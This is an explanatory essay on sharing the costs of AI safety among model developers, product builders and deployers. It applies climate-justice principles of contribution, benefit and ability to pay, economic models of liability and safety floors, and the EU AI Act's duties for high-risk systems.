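Simon Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, doesn't see why the distinction between punishing people and charging them should matter so much. If it is unfair to punish people for harm they couldn't have foreseen, it may also be unfair to charge them heavily for it. He would charge polluters for excess emissions only from about 1990, when ignorance stopped being a good excuse. This dispute matters less for a fund that announces its charges in advance, because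 a developer that knows the rule and keeps selling can hardly claim to be surprised.

Measuring contribution is a bigger problem. Caney distinguishes two versions of the "polluter pays" principle. In the micro-version, a polluter pays for the damage traceable to its own actions. In the macro-version, polluters as a group pay for the total damage, each in proportion to how much it polluted. The fund would need something like the macro-version, because nobody can know in advance which model will cause incidents.

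Countries can count their emissions in tonnes, and a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, but AI risk has no such unit. The same model may be harmless when it suggests recipes and dangerous when it assesses chest pain. The fund could use a proxy, such as the number of users, the computing power used in training or the failure rate in tests, but each would give different shares, and developer A would surely dispute its 70%. Experts can also rate how vulnerable different groups are to AI harm, but they can't tell from those ratings who creates the danger.

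Caney adds that the principle is incomplete without an account of what people are entitled to emit. AI needs a similar baseline. Suppose A creates 70% of the risk through a vast number of well-tested uses, and B creates 20% through a few reckless ones. A fund that charges for all risk would charge A the most. If the fund charged only for risk beyond what a minimum safety standard allows, B might owe nearly the whole amount.

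### Paying for what you gain

Shue also faces the objection that people today didn't burn the coal of the nineteenth century. He answers that they still enjoy its benefits, such as better medical care, schooling and incomes. Caney calls this the "beneficiary pays" principle, which holds that people who benefit from an activity that harms others should help prevent or repair the harm. He points out that it replaces the polluter pays principle rather than extending it, since a beneficiary may never have polluted.

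Caney also doubts that it works for old emissions. Without industrialisation, different people would have met and had different children, so nobody alive today would have existed to be worse off. This puzzle, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem, complicates claims about distant ancestors but need not affect a fund that charges existing companies for this year's gains.

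Dividing the burden according to who benefits is difficult with AI because the benefits spread widely. In the triage case, the large developer earns fees, the vendor earns a margin, the hospital saves nurses' time, and patients with minor complaints may get home sooner. If the fund charged everyone who benefits, patients would pay part of the bill, including those the tool might later injure.

The fund could count only commercial gains, which are easier to audit. A developer that gives away a popular service, or spends heavily to win customers, would then appear to benefit little. This could be a serious gap if free services reach the most people.

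Even so, ignoring benefit completely would be odd. The deployers in the example create little of the risk and have little spare money, but they chose to use AI because it saves them work. *Climatic Justice and Atmospheric Burdens* defends a limited role for benefit in climate policy. It combines benefit with wealth and historical responsibility at successive stages of identifying, allocating and discharging the burdens.

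### Paying what you can afford

Shue's second principle is that when parties must all contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. He illustrates it with three parties earning $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, where the poorest needs $750 to survive. If each pays a third of its income, the richest pays ten times as much as the poorest and still has $6,000. The poorest has $600 and can't survive, so a flat rate seems fair only if we ignore what each party has left.

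The same thing could happen within the invented fund. The deployers' £10 million would come from organisations of very different sizes, so an equal fee might be trivial for an insurer but impossible for a village clinic to pay.

The usual objection to dividing burdens by ability is that people will work less if they must pay more whenever they succeed. Shue replies that people need some incentive to produce, but not an unlimited one, and that how much they need is a factual question. This reply is reasonable when ability means income, because most companies will still want profits after paying a levy. It is less convincing when ability means skill, because a company that expects a safety team to bring it extra work may hire salespeople instead.

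A sensible fund would therefore measure a company's ability to contribute by its revenue or profit rather than the size of its safety team, and count useful safety work towards its payment. A developer that owes £60 million and already runs £15 million worth of tests for the whole industry could pay the remaining £45 million in cash. An independent assessor would have to check that the tests were worth that much.

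Miller dislikes charging countries for their success. He thinks many will feel they earned their wealth and will resist paying more per person because of it. He proposes "equal sacrifice", which exempts countries with endemic poverty and has the others each give up the same amount of economic growth per person. Their emissions cuts can differ a lot, since some countries can switch to clean energy more cheaply than others. A country that has already made the easy cuts would have to cut less from now on, because each further cut costs it more.

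That last feature is attractive for AI, because a developer that had already fixed its cheapest safety problems would face fewer new ones. But Miller admits that an independent body would have to estimate the cost of each country's cuts. This would be harder for AI companies, since they know far more about their own systems than any regulator does and would gain by exaggerating their costs. Cost per person also has no obvious corporate equivalent. Developer A has a weaker case than most countries for having earned its wealth if that wealth comes from the product that creates the risk.

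### Combining the principles

States have already tried to combine two of these principles, contribution and ability, in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). In Principle 7, they agreed that they have "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that every state has some responsibility for the global environment, but not the same amount. The developed countries acknowledged theirs because of the pressure their societies put on the environment (contribution) and the technology and money they command (ability), but the principle doesn't mention benefit.

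The Declaration contains no formula for weighing the two, which probably made it easier to sign. The United States still recorded a formal reservation. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, the country rejected any interpretation of Principle 7 that implied it had accepted international obligations or liabilities. AI companies could similarly sign a statement about shared but unequal responsibility and still disagree completely about what they owe.

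Caney's more definite "hybrid account" requires everyone to stay within an emissions quota, and those who exceed it to compensate for the harm. The most advantaged must then deal with the remaining emissions, which come from people who are dead, were excusably ignorant or can't be made to compensate. They must also build institutions that discourage future cheating. Principle 7 concerns states, whereas Caney's duties can fall on individuals and other parties.

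If the AI fund could attribute half its costs to the parties that create particular risks, and charged the other half according to ability to pay, A would owe £65 million, B £25 million and the deployers £10 million.

In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001) and later work, Miller develops a broader theory of who should put a bad situation right. Miller argues that a party can be linked to people in trouble because it caused their situation, is morally to blame for it, benefited from it, is able to fix it, or belongs to the same community. None of these links always takes priority, so we have to weigh them case by case.

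If the fund gave equal weight to risk, benefit and ability, A would pay about £57 million, B about £23 million and the deployers £20 million. If it counted risk twice, they would pay £60 million, £22.5 million and £17.5 million. A's bill ranges from £40 million to £70 million when one principle is used alone, but only from £57 million to £65 million under the three mixtures. The companies might find it easier to agree on a mixture, though the deployers would care whether it included benefit, since counting benefit roughly doubles their bill.

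In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks objects that Miller's theory may let states escape the duty to remedy suffering that they caused and are to blame for. A careless AI vendor with no money could escape in the same way if a richer company was better placed to help. It seems reasonable to ask the richer company to act first, but the vendor should still owe that company what it spent.

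### Small firms and open-weight developers

Shue's third principle is a guaranteed minimum. When resources are plentiful, it is unfair to leave some people without enough for a decent life, and nobody should ask people below that level to make sacrifices for a common project. The argument applies to people who depend on small companies, but it doesn't transfer directly to the companies themselves, because a start-up has no right to survive. For example, if a safety levy closes the only clinic in a town, the patients lose more than the owner does.

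Small firms can also create large risks. A company of five people could sell a triage tool to hundreds of surgeries. Exempting it from the fund's charges might be fair, but exempting it from the safety floor would leave patients at those surgeries with less protection than everyone else. Caney thinks a poor country that pollutes heavily and later becomes rich for unrelated reasons should then pay for its earlier pollution. A fund could likewise postpone a small vendor's bill until the vendor can afford it, instead of cancelling it.

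All three principles are hard to apply to open-weight developers, who publish the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can download and run it. Their contribution to risk is hard to trace because they may not know who uses the model. Most of the benefit goes to users, and the developer may earn nothing directly. Developers' ability to pay also varies widely, since both a company like Meta and a university laboratory can release a model.

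A levy on sales would miss free models, but a levy based on a developer's total resources would at least reach a company that gives models away, such as Meta. Such a company may owe less under the benefit principle, but a free model can misread chest pain as easily as a paid one.

### When one party refuses to pay

Suppose the parties adopt the ability rule and B refuses to pay its £30 million. If A and the deployers cover the gap in proportion to their ability, six to one, A pays about £85.7 million and the deployers about £14.3 million, a 43% increase for each. If they don't cover it, the fund has £70 million and pays for less testing.

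Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, describes the general problem of whether members of a group must do more when others choose not to do their fair share. The group could prevent some harm together, and each member knows its fair share of the work.

The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that people don't have to make up for others who fail to do their share. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain in *Partial Compliance Theory*, a survey of the debate, that Murphy treats the duty to help people in need as belonging to the whole group of potential helpers, with each owing only a fair share of the group's task. On this view, A owes £60 million and the deployers £10 million, whatever B does.

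Murphy doesn't treat duties not to harm this way, because each person holds them individually. The fund involves both kinds of duty. When A pays to test its own model, it is trying not to harm its customers' patients, and B's behaviour doesn't justify doing less. When A pays to test B's model, it is closer to a bystander helping someone else's victims, so Murphy's limit is more plausible for this payment than for the first.

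Miller also thinks that compliant parties generally needn't make up for those who don't comply. It is unfair to make them do more than their share, and the shirkers will have even less reason to contribute if others always cover for them. He makes an exception if the world is close to a tipping point and disaster will follow unless somebody acts.

He is equally firm that compliant parties mustn't do less than their share. In the fund example, B's refusal means that only 70% of the money due has arrived. If A and the deployers cut their own payments to 70% of their shares to match, the fund would have £49 million, or 49% of the money due. Matching that percentage would leave about £34 million, and a few more rounds would leave almost nothing.

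Critics of Murphy and Miller often use a case that Kugelberg and Stemplowska credit to the philosopher Peter Singer. Ten adults find ten children drowning in a pond. A fair share is one rescue each, but nine of the adults walk away. It seems monstrous for the last adult to save one child and go home. Murphy and Miller wouldn't recommend this either. Murphy allows that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, and Miller thinks the adult has a humanitarian duty to rescue more children, though not a duty of justice. But Murphy's exception doesn't cover repeated emergencies, which an annual incident-response fund is meant to handle.

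Kugelberg and Stemplowska argue against fixed shares. If one adult quickly saves all ten children, the other nine no longer have to save anyone. What each person owes therefore depends on what others have done, and it is hard to see why it could fall when others do more but never rise when they do less. They also ask when we should fix the shares if the adults arrive at different times. The fund would have the same problem, because AI companies constantly enter and leave the market.

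The blog post *Fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) argues that if it is unfair for people who do their share to suffer because of others' moral failings, it is also unfair for people in desperate need, who suffer much more.

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees that it is unfair to have to do extra work because others shirk, but blames the shirkers rather than the principle that requires the work. Shirkers wrong both the people they fail to rescue and those who have to do more as a result. Someone could therefore have a duty to cover part of a shirker's share and also have a legitimate complaint against the shirker. Following the philosopher Karnein, Finley is also inclined to think that the unfairness doesn't weaken the duty to help but may affect what compensation the shirkers owe.

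Finley's view suits the AI fund best, because patients are not involved in the dispute between A and B. A and the deployers should cover the gap, at least if they can bear the cost and the testing is important. B should then owe A £25.7 million and the deployers £4.3 million. Under joint and several liability, defendants who pay more than their share can similarly recover the excess from the others.

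They would first have to agree on how to divide the gap, which reopens the original dispute. Splitting it by benefit would add £15 million to each bill, so the deployers would pay £25 million rather than £14.3 million. Caney might well charge the whole £30 million to A, as the most advantaged party.

Miller's worry about incentives remains, because a debt that nobody can collect gives B no incentive to pay next year. An industry standards body could expel B, but B might not mind. A government could make payment a condition of selling AI products, or collect the money as a tax.

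### Taxes and levies on AI

American politicians have proposed several taxes on AI, though mostly for other purposes. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe the state of the debate in mid-2026:

- Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund.
- Senator Mark Kelly proposed an "AI Horizon Fund", which technology firms would finance, to support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures.
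- Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an AI tax, with attention to the energy that data centres use.
- Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.
- OpenAI revived an idea of its chief executive, Sam Altman, for an "American Equity Fund" that would distribute gains from owning AI capital.

Most of these proposals would share out AI companies' gains or charge them for energy use. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax could also pay for oversight, including monitoring, audits and expert staff, which governments struggle to fund. They also see a political advantage, since Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while many other laws need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

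The choice of what to tax partly determines which principle applies. A tax on a harmful activity divides the burden by contribution to the harm, while a tax on unusually high profits divides it by benefit and, roughly, by ability to pay. Electricity use is easy to tax because utilities already meter it, but it is a poor measure of danger, since a carelessly built triage assistant may use no more power than a well-tested one.

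The company that pays a tax may not bear its cost. If A raised its prices enough to recover half of its £60 million bill, and all of its customers were deployers in the scheme, A would bear £30 million, B £30 million and the deployers £40 million. A charge meant to reflect ability to pay would then fall most heavily on the parties least able to pay. Higher prices would defeat the aim of sparing small clinics, though Faivre and Cen note that they can be useful for reducing demand for something harmful.

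Legislators could exempt firms whose models are below a certain size and give credits to firms that meet safety benchmarks, which would partly offset the penalty for building safety capacity. Faivre and Cen warn that these measures make a tax harder to enforce and easier to game. Companies might also move their computing to places with lower taxes. Unless the law reserves the revenue for safety work, a government can spend it on something else.

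### Harm that crosses borders

A national levy does little for people harmed abroad. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical advice chatbot on an American developer's open model, such as some versions of Meta's Llama. If the chatbot gives people false health information, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's liability is unsettled. The company's country may also lack the courts, regulators and insurance market that victims would need.

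Patients in the country where the chatbot is deployed would face the risk, although their country had done little to create it and could do little to reduce it. The principles of contribution and ability would both assign much of the burden to the developer. The principle of benefit would shift some of it back to the patients' country, because the local company earns money from the chatbot and many patients may get useful advice.

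Shue's guaranteed minimum is a good reason to limit that last share. He compares rich countries that want poor ones to help with global warming to someone who asks a starving man to stop looking for food and repair a leaking roof, without offering him a meal. The plan only works if poor countries cooperate, but he thinks they shouldn't have to pay even for their own cooperation. A country short of doctors could reasonably agree to report AI incidents if somebody else paid for the reporting system. It would be unfair to expect it to cut its health budget to audit foreign models.

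For compensation, Tran looks to vaccine injury programmes and the international conventions on nuclear accidents, in which public or partly public schemes fill gaps that private insurance leaves. Both include strict liability and pooled funds. Vaccination protects the public in a way that a commercial chatbot may not, so using taxpayers' money to cover the chatbot's risks is harder to justify. Tran also expects rivalry between states over AI to hinder such schemes, and deliberately proposes no particular institution.

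The environmental precedent isn't very encouraging. In Principle 13 of the Rio Declaration, states promised to cooperate in developing international law on compensation for environmental damage across borders, but the American reservation to Principle 7 suggests how reluctant a rich state can be to agree to pay. A poorer country could act alone by making developers pay into a compensation fund before they sell there. This might work for a country with a large market, but a small one has less leverage because the developer can leave, and the developer's open-weight models will still be available to download.

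## Economic models of where to place safety requirements

The hypothetical AI fund had a fixed bill of £100 million, and the companies only had to agree on who would pay it. A rule that requires safety work has less predictable effects, because companies respond to it. If a regulator tells the triage vendor to test more, the developer of the underlying model may test less. Economists and legal scholars have studied such responses since about 1970, first for accidents in general and recently for AI supply chains.

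### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of preventing them. The law should therefore make the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost, pay for it. That party will prevent the accident if prevention costs less than the harm, and otherwise will pay for the harm.

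Suppose a triage model used in 200 hospitals doesn't recognise jaw pain as a sign of a heart attack. The developer could retrain the model for £50,000, or each hospital could spend £2,000 training its nurses to catch the error, for a total of £400,000. The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider. But if the error happens only because one hospital's form cuts off long answers, that hospital can fix it for almost nothing, and the developer might never find it.

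It is often hard to know in advance which of these cases applies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no single company in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of the system. A judge can sometimes work out afterwards who could have prevented the accident most cheaply, but this only influences companies that can predict the judge's decision. If the developer and the hospital each expect the judge to choose the other, neither will try to prevent the accident.

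Preventing many accidents also requires precautions by more than one company. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that doesn't stand to lose money from it will probably invest too little in reducing it. For example, the person who approves an AI agent's last step may be liable for an error, while the designer of the memory component that caused it is not.

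### When rules work better than liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares liability after an accident with safety rules set in advance as ways of making companies careful. He says the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

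With AI, the first consideration often favours liability, because a company usually knows its own product better than a regulator does. The next two favour rules, at least for small vendors and for patients who can't see inside the supply chain. The cost of administering rules or liability could favour either. A regulator has to check many products that will never hurt anyone, but a lawsuit over a language model can be very expensive.

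*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines companies that can't pay the damages they owe. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were for $30,000, since they can't lose more than they have. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on making it safe, if an accident could cause billions in losses.

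The type of liability also affects whether a vendor takes precautions. Suppose an accident would cost patients £10 million, and a £200,000 test would reduce its probability from 10% to 5%. The test is worth doing because it prevents £500,000 of expected harm. But under strict liability, a vendor with only £3 million in assets would save just £150,000 (5% of £3 million) by testing, so it skips the test. Under fault-based liability, a vendor that does the test owes nothing if an accident still happens. Testing then saves it £300,000 (10% of £3 million), so it does the test.

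Shavell proves a general version of this result. Fault-based liability can keep a fairly poor company careful when strict liability wouldn't, because taking proper care removes the liability. It doesn't help with the poorest companies, so a vendor with £1 million would skip the test under either rule. Fault-based liability also relies on courts being able to tell whether the vendor did the test.

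A single safety standard for all companies is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the regulator sets one because it doesn't know how dangerous each company is. Liability adjusts better to differences between companies, but it is too weak if they can't pay for all the harm they cause or if victims don't sue. A vendor that could cause £10 million of harm, but has only £3 million and expects victims to sue half the time, will behave as if the harm were £1.5 million.

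Shavell finds that it is often best to combine a minimum safety standard with liability. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, and liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it. If companies are too poor to pay damages, or too few victims sue, liability adds nothing and safety depends on the standard alone.

Each company in these models causes its own accidents. A floor can have stranger effects when one company builds on another's product.

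### Free-riding in teams

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) helps explain why sharing a result can weaken each person's incentive to work. If two partners split their profits equally, each does all of their own extra work but receives only half of what it earns, so both do less than they would like each other to do. Holmström showed that if the partners can observe only their joint result, no way of dividing all of it between them solves this problem. An outsider can help, for example by withholding everyone's pay when the team misses a target.

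An AI developer and a vendor that share a product's revenue are a team of this kind. The main difference is that the developer works first and the vendor can see what it did.

### A developer, a product builder and a regulator

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this situation as a game between a developer and a product builder, a company that adapts the developer's model for a particular use. The triage vendor is an example. The game has five steps:

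1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the developer's model, for the builder's finished product, or for both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer decides how safe to make the model and pays for that work.
4. The builder decides how much safety to add and pays for it.
5. The product earns revenue, which the companies split as agreed.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

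In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. Revenue is proportional to the finished product's safety, and the cost of each company's work rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The profits are:

- Developer: δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²
- Builder: (1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the safety of the developer's model, β₁ is the safety of the finished product, r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of the revenue, and c₀ and c₁ are the cost coefficients.

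Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over δ. The game is easier to follow with δ fixed at one half, r at 2 and both cost coefficients at 1. Each company then receives 1 for every unit of final safety and pays the square of the safety it adds.

The builder moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. With no floor, adding an amount *a* of safety earns the builder *a* and costs it *a*², and the difference is largest when *a* is 0.5. The builder therefore adds 0.5 whatever the developer has done. The developer can predict this, so it knows that each unit of safety it adds will raise final safety by one unit. It faces the same calculation and also chooses 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company nets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

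This example illustrates Holmström's problem. An extra unit of safety brings in 2, but the company that pays for it considers only its own half of that gain. If the two companies merged, each would add 1 unit, final safety would be 2.0, and each half of the merged company would earn 1.

### How a weak floor can lower safety

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.9. This looks harmless, since the product already reaches 1.0.

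The developer, however, now knows that the product will reach a safety level of 0.9 even if the developer does no safety work. The builder would then have to supply the whole 0.9, which costs 0.81 and leaves a profit of 0.09, still better than walking away. The developer receives 0.90 and spends nothing, so it earns more than the 0.75 it had before. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

A little safety work wouldn't help the developer. Any safety it adds up to 0.4 only saves the builder work, because the builder still stops at 0.9, so the developer pays for it and gets no extra revenue. Beyond 0.4, final safety rises, but the developer's best choice there is to return to 0.5 and earn 0.75.

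In this version of the game, a safety floor that applies only to the builder lowers safety if it is set between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75, the developer would earn less than 0.75 by doing nothing, so it carries on as before. Above 1.0, the floor raises safety but leaves the builder worse off. If the regulator requires 1.2, the developer contributes about 0.10, just enough to keep the builder from leaving. The developer then earns 1.19 and the builder earns nothing.

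Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the one-number game with these cost curves, some weak floor backfires however the companies split the revenue, as long as both get a share. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the developer's share is larger. But the drop in safety can be small. In the example they use to prove that backfiring is possible, safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

In another version of the model, the companies invest in performance as well as safety. In one example with a single developer and three builders, a minimum safety requirement on the builders alone reduced safety in two of the three products and lowered total safety. In some simulations of this version, the developer spent its money only on performance and left safety to the builder.

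### Floors for both companies

The outcome is better if the regulator requires a safety level of 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 from the finished product. The developer does exactly 0.6, since doing slightly more would only save the builder money. The builder would prefer to add only 0.5, for a total of 1.1, but the product requirement makes it add 0.6. Each company receives 1.2 and spends 0.36, so each earns 0.84.

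| Floor | Developer's safety | Final safety | Developer earns | Builder earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 on builder | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 on builder | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 on developer | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 on developer, 1.2 on builder | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The third and fifth rows have the same final safety, so a regulator that tested only finished products couldn't tell them apart. In one case the developer takes all the profit, and in the other the companies earn equal profits.

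Both companies gain from the pair of floors, but they need a regulator to impose them because the builder moves last and can break an informal agreement. Suppose they agree on 0.6 and 1.2. Once the developer has done its part, the builder can stop at 1.1 and earn 0.85 instead of 0.84. That leaves the developer with 0.74, less than it earned with no agreement. The developer expects this, so it does only 0.5. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both gain from cooperating but each does better by cheating. They suggest this problem may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

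If a regulator can measure a product's safety accurately enough to enforce a minimum, the developer could perhaps achieve the same result by requiring that level in its terms of sale. The model assumes that such terms can't be enforced. This assumption is more plausible for a developer with thousands of small customers, since it would have to test all their products, than for one with a few large customers.

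### A market with competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about floors. In its model, one provider (called the developer above) supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If the chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency would lose reputation or pay a fine.

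The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee for using the model. The firms then do any extra safety training they want and decide how much to sell. The provider's training suits each firm's work less well than the firm's own training, but it benefits every firm.

Each firm has a target level of safety, beyond which more training would cost the firm more than the accidents it would prevent. If the target is 100 units and the provider's training is worth 40, each firm adds 60. If the provider's training were worth only 20, each firm would add 80.

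A floor of 90 on the finished products changes nothing, because the firms already reach 100. A floor of 120 makes them do more, and Tsoy proves that the provider doesn't reduce its own training in response. If a floor requires the provider to contribute 50, each firm adds 50 instead of 60, and final safety stays at 100. A floor on the provider raises final safety only if it exceeds the firms' own target. A lower floor can still be useful, because it is often cheaper for the provider to do the training once than for ten firms to do it separately.

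Although the provider never pays for accidents in the basic model, it has a reason to prevent them. Safer AI saves the firms money, so they will pay a higher fee for it. But bargaining gives the provider only part of what they save. Suppose extra training would save ten firms £100,000 each, and a flat fee splits each firm's gain equally with the provider. The provider can collect £500,000 of the £1 million. If the training costs £700,000, the provider won't do it, even though the industry would be £300,000 better off. The firms would be willing to cover the £200,000 shortfall together, but each one bargains alone.

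The firms, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, partly because a firm with fewer accidents takes customers from its rivals. Total profit leaves out the customers, and even the broader measure that Tsoy calls "market welfare" doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to them, so this result doesn't show that the firms invest too much in safety.

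Under strict floors, firms may also stop using the language model if they have to do too much extra training, and the provider may leave the market if it has to do too much. Tsoy suggests that subsidies for safety work could avoid this, though the regulator would have to fund them.

In another result, if the regulator moves some of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it, and everyone's safety work and profits stay the same. Who is liable therefore barely matters between companies that can bargain freely. This result doesn't apply to Shavell's poor vendor, because it depends on both sides being able to pay.

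Competition can also work against safety. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one provider and two competing firms that pay to adapt its model. The paper studies product quality rather than safety, but the reasoning may carry over if customers regard safety as part of quality. When a policy pushes prices down, the firms earn less from each improvement and may invest less in quality. Policies that make firms compete on quality always help consumers in the model, though they reduce the firms' profits. This is an argument for making it easy to compare the safety of AI products as well as their prices.

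### Why only one model backfires

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the cost curves that Laufer and colleagues use and to their lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. Their game does include bargaining, but the parties bargain before the developer has done any safety work. This timing seems to matter most, because once the revenue split is fixed, a developer that leaves all the work to the builder doesn't have to compensate the builder for it. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, firms pay the provider less when they expect to do more of the work themselves.

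We can check this by changing how the developer is paid in the worked game without changing the cost curves. Suppose the developer does its safety work first, then the companies agree on a flat fee that splits the remaining gain equally. After paying the fee, the builder keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds, so it adds 1.0 instead of 0.5. The developer still does 0.5, so final safety is 1.5, and the developer earns 0.75.

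If the regulator sets a floor of 1.4 on the builder, a developer that does nothing leaves the builder with all the work. The product brings in 2.8 and the builder's work costs 1.96, so the developer's half of the difference is 0.42, and it does better by continuing as before. No floor below 1.5 reduces safety in this version of the game, and a floor of 1.8 makes the developer raise its contribution from 0.5 to 0.6.

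The cost curves also matter. Without a floor, Laufer and colleagues' builder adds the same amount of safety however much the developer has already provided, so final safety depends on the developer's work. Tsoy's firms top up to a fixed target, so they do more if the provider does less. Competition seems less important here, because in Tsoy's approximation each firm's safety work doesn't depend on its rivals'.

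Real contracts vary in how the price is set. Qian and colleagues describe providers that charge by the amount of data a firm uses to adapt the model and by how much it then uses the result. A small vendor that pays a published price has little chance to negotiate a discount for the extra safety work the model needs, so its position is closer to the game in which a weak safety floor backfires. A large hospital group that tests a model before agreeing on a fee is closer to the firms in Tsoy's analysis.

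In Laufer and colleagues' game, the builder can only accept the developer's work or walk away. A builder that can switch developers would also be better protected, because a rival developer that did some of the safety work could easily win over a builder earning 0.09. Both papers rely on equations, and Laufer and colleagues also run simulations, but neither paper uses data from real companies, so we don't know how common backfiring would be.

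### Bystanders, catastrophes and cheating

Both models leave out people who are neither buyers nor sellers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a typical market failure in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm falls on third parties or is hard to trace. It gives the example of AI-made intimate images, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harm.

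In the worked game with an equal revenue split, suppose each unit of final safety also spares bystanders harm worth 1. The best outcome for everyone combined is then a final safety of 3.0, with each company adding 1.5. The companies would prefer 2.0, where each would earn 1. Floors that required 3.0 would leave each with 0.75, the same as with no rule. The companies might well support regulation in public while lobbying for a weaker version.

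Tsoy models harm to consumers in an appendix and finds that this harm doesn't always justify more safety work. Safety work can make the product cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of it, and every sale still carries some risk. This is a reasonable point about ordinary errors, but the calculation leaves out harm to people who never bought the product.

Tsoy's model also explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It covers errors that become steadily rarer as companies collect more training data, and a single disaster may not follow that pattern. Laufer and colleagues' game has no disasters either, since safety matters to the companies only through revenue. Shavell's example of a nuclear plant is a better guide to catastrophic risks, because a company that could cause billions in losses may have only a small fraction of that to lose. Catastrophic risk also changes how we should think about companies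 leaving the market. In the worked game, nobody would build the product if the floors were above 2 for the developer and 4 for the builder. That would be a waste if the product were a travel chatbot, but it might be the right result if the product could kill thousands of people.

Finally, both models assume that companies obey the floors. In the worked game, the builder facing a floor of 0.9 on its own earns 0.09 if it complies and 0.25 if it secretly adds only 0.5. If the developer trusted the floor and did nothing, final safety would then be 0.5, half of what it was with no rule. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the fine must exceed 1.6 to make cheating unprofitable. That is about 18 times the builder's profit from complying, so the builder probably couldn't pay it.

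With floors of 0.6 and 1.2, the builder gains only 0.01 by cheating, so a fine of just over 0.1 would deter it. The developer has much more to gain. If it secretly cut its work to 0.10 while the builder still had to reach 1.2, its profit would rise from 0.84 to 1.19. At the same rate of detection, the fine would have to exceed 3.5, or about four times its honest profit. A regulator with few inspectors should therefore probably send most of them to the developer.

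## Safety duties that laws assign to developers and deployers

Most AI statutes require procedures, such as testing, record-keeping and incident reports, because legislators can rarely require a minimum level of safety. The regulator in the economic models can do so by measuring how safe a product is, but there is no agreed way to express a language model's safety as a single number. Legislators must also decide which companies have to carry out the procedures. They can select companies by their role in the supply chain, by what people use the AI for, by the computing power used to train it, or by revenue.

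### High-risk systems in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, begins by regulating AI according to how it is used. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists robot-assisted surgery, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as high-risk examples. Chatbots and deepfakes mostly have transparency duties, and other systems have no requirements. A European Commission FAQ cites an estimate from when the law was being drafted that 85% of AI systems would have no requirements.

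The Act distinguishes the provider of a high-risk system from its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under the provider's own name. A vendor can therefore be a provider without training or modifying a model.

Suppose the hospital with the triage assistant were in Dublin. Under the Act, the vendor would be the assistant's provider and the hospital would be its deployer. The assistant would be high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes triage systems for emergency patients. It might also be high-risk as a medical device. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) explains that the Act generally treats AI in medical devices as high-risk.

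The vendor must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, and design the assistant to keep logs and allow human oversight. The vendor must also register the assistant in an EU database, write instructions for hospitals, and complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against the Act's requirements.

The hospital has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text of the rule for deployers. It must:

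- follow the vendor's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell affected staff and patients that it uses the system
- monitor the assistant, and if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk, stop using it and alert the vendor and the regulator
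- report serious incidents immediately, first to the vendor and then to the regulator.

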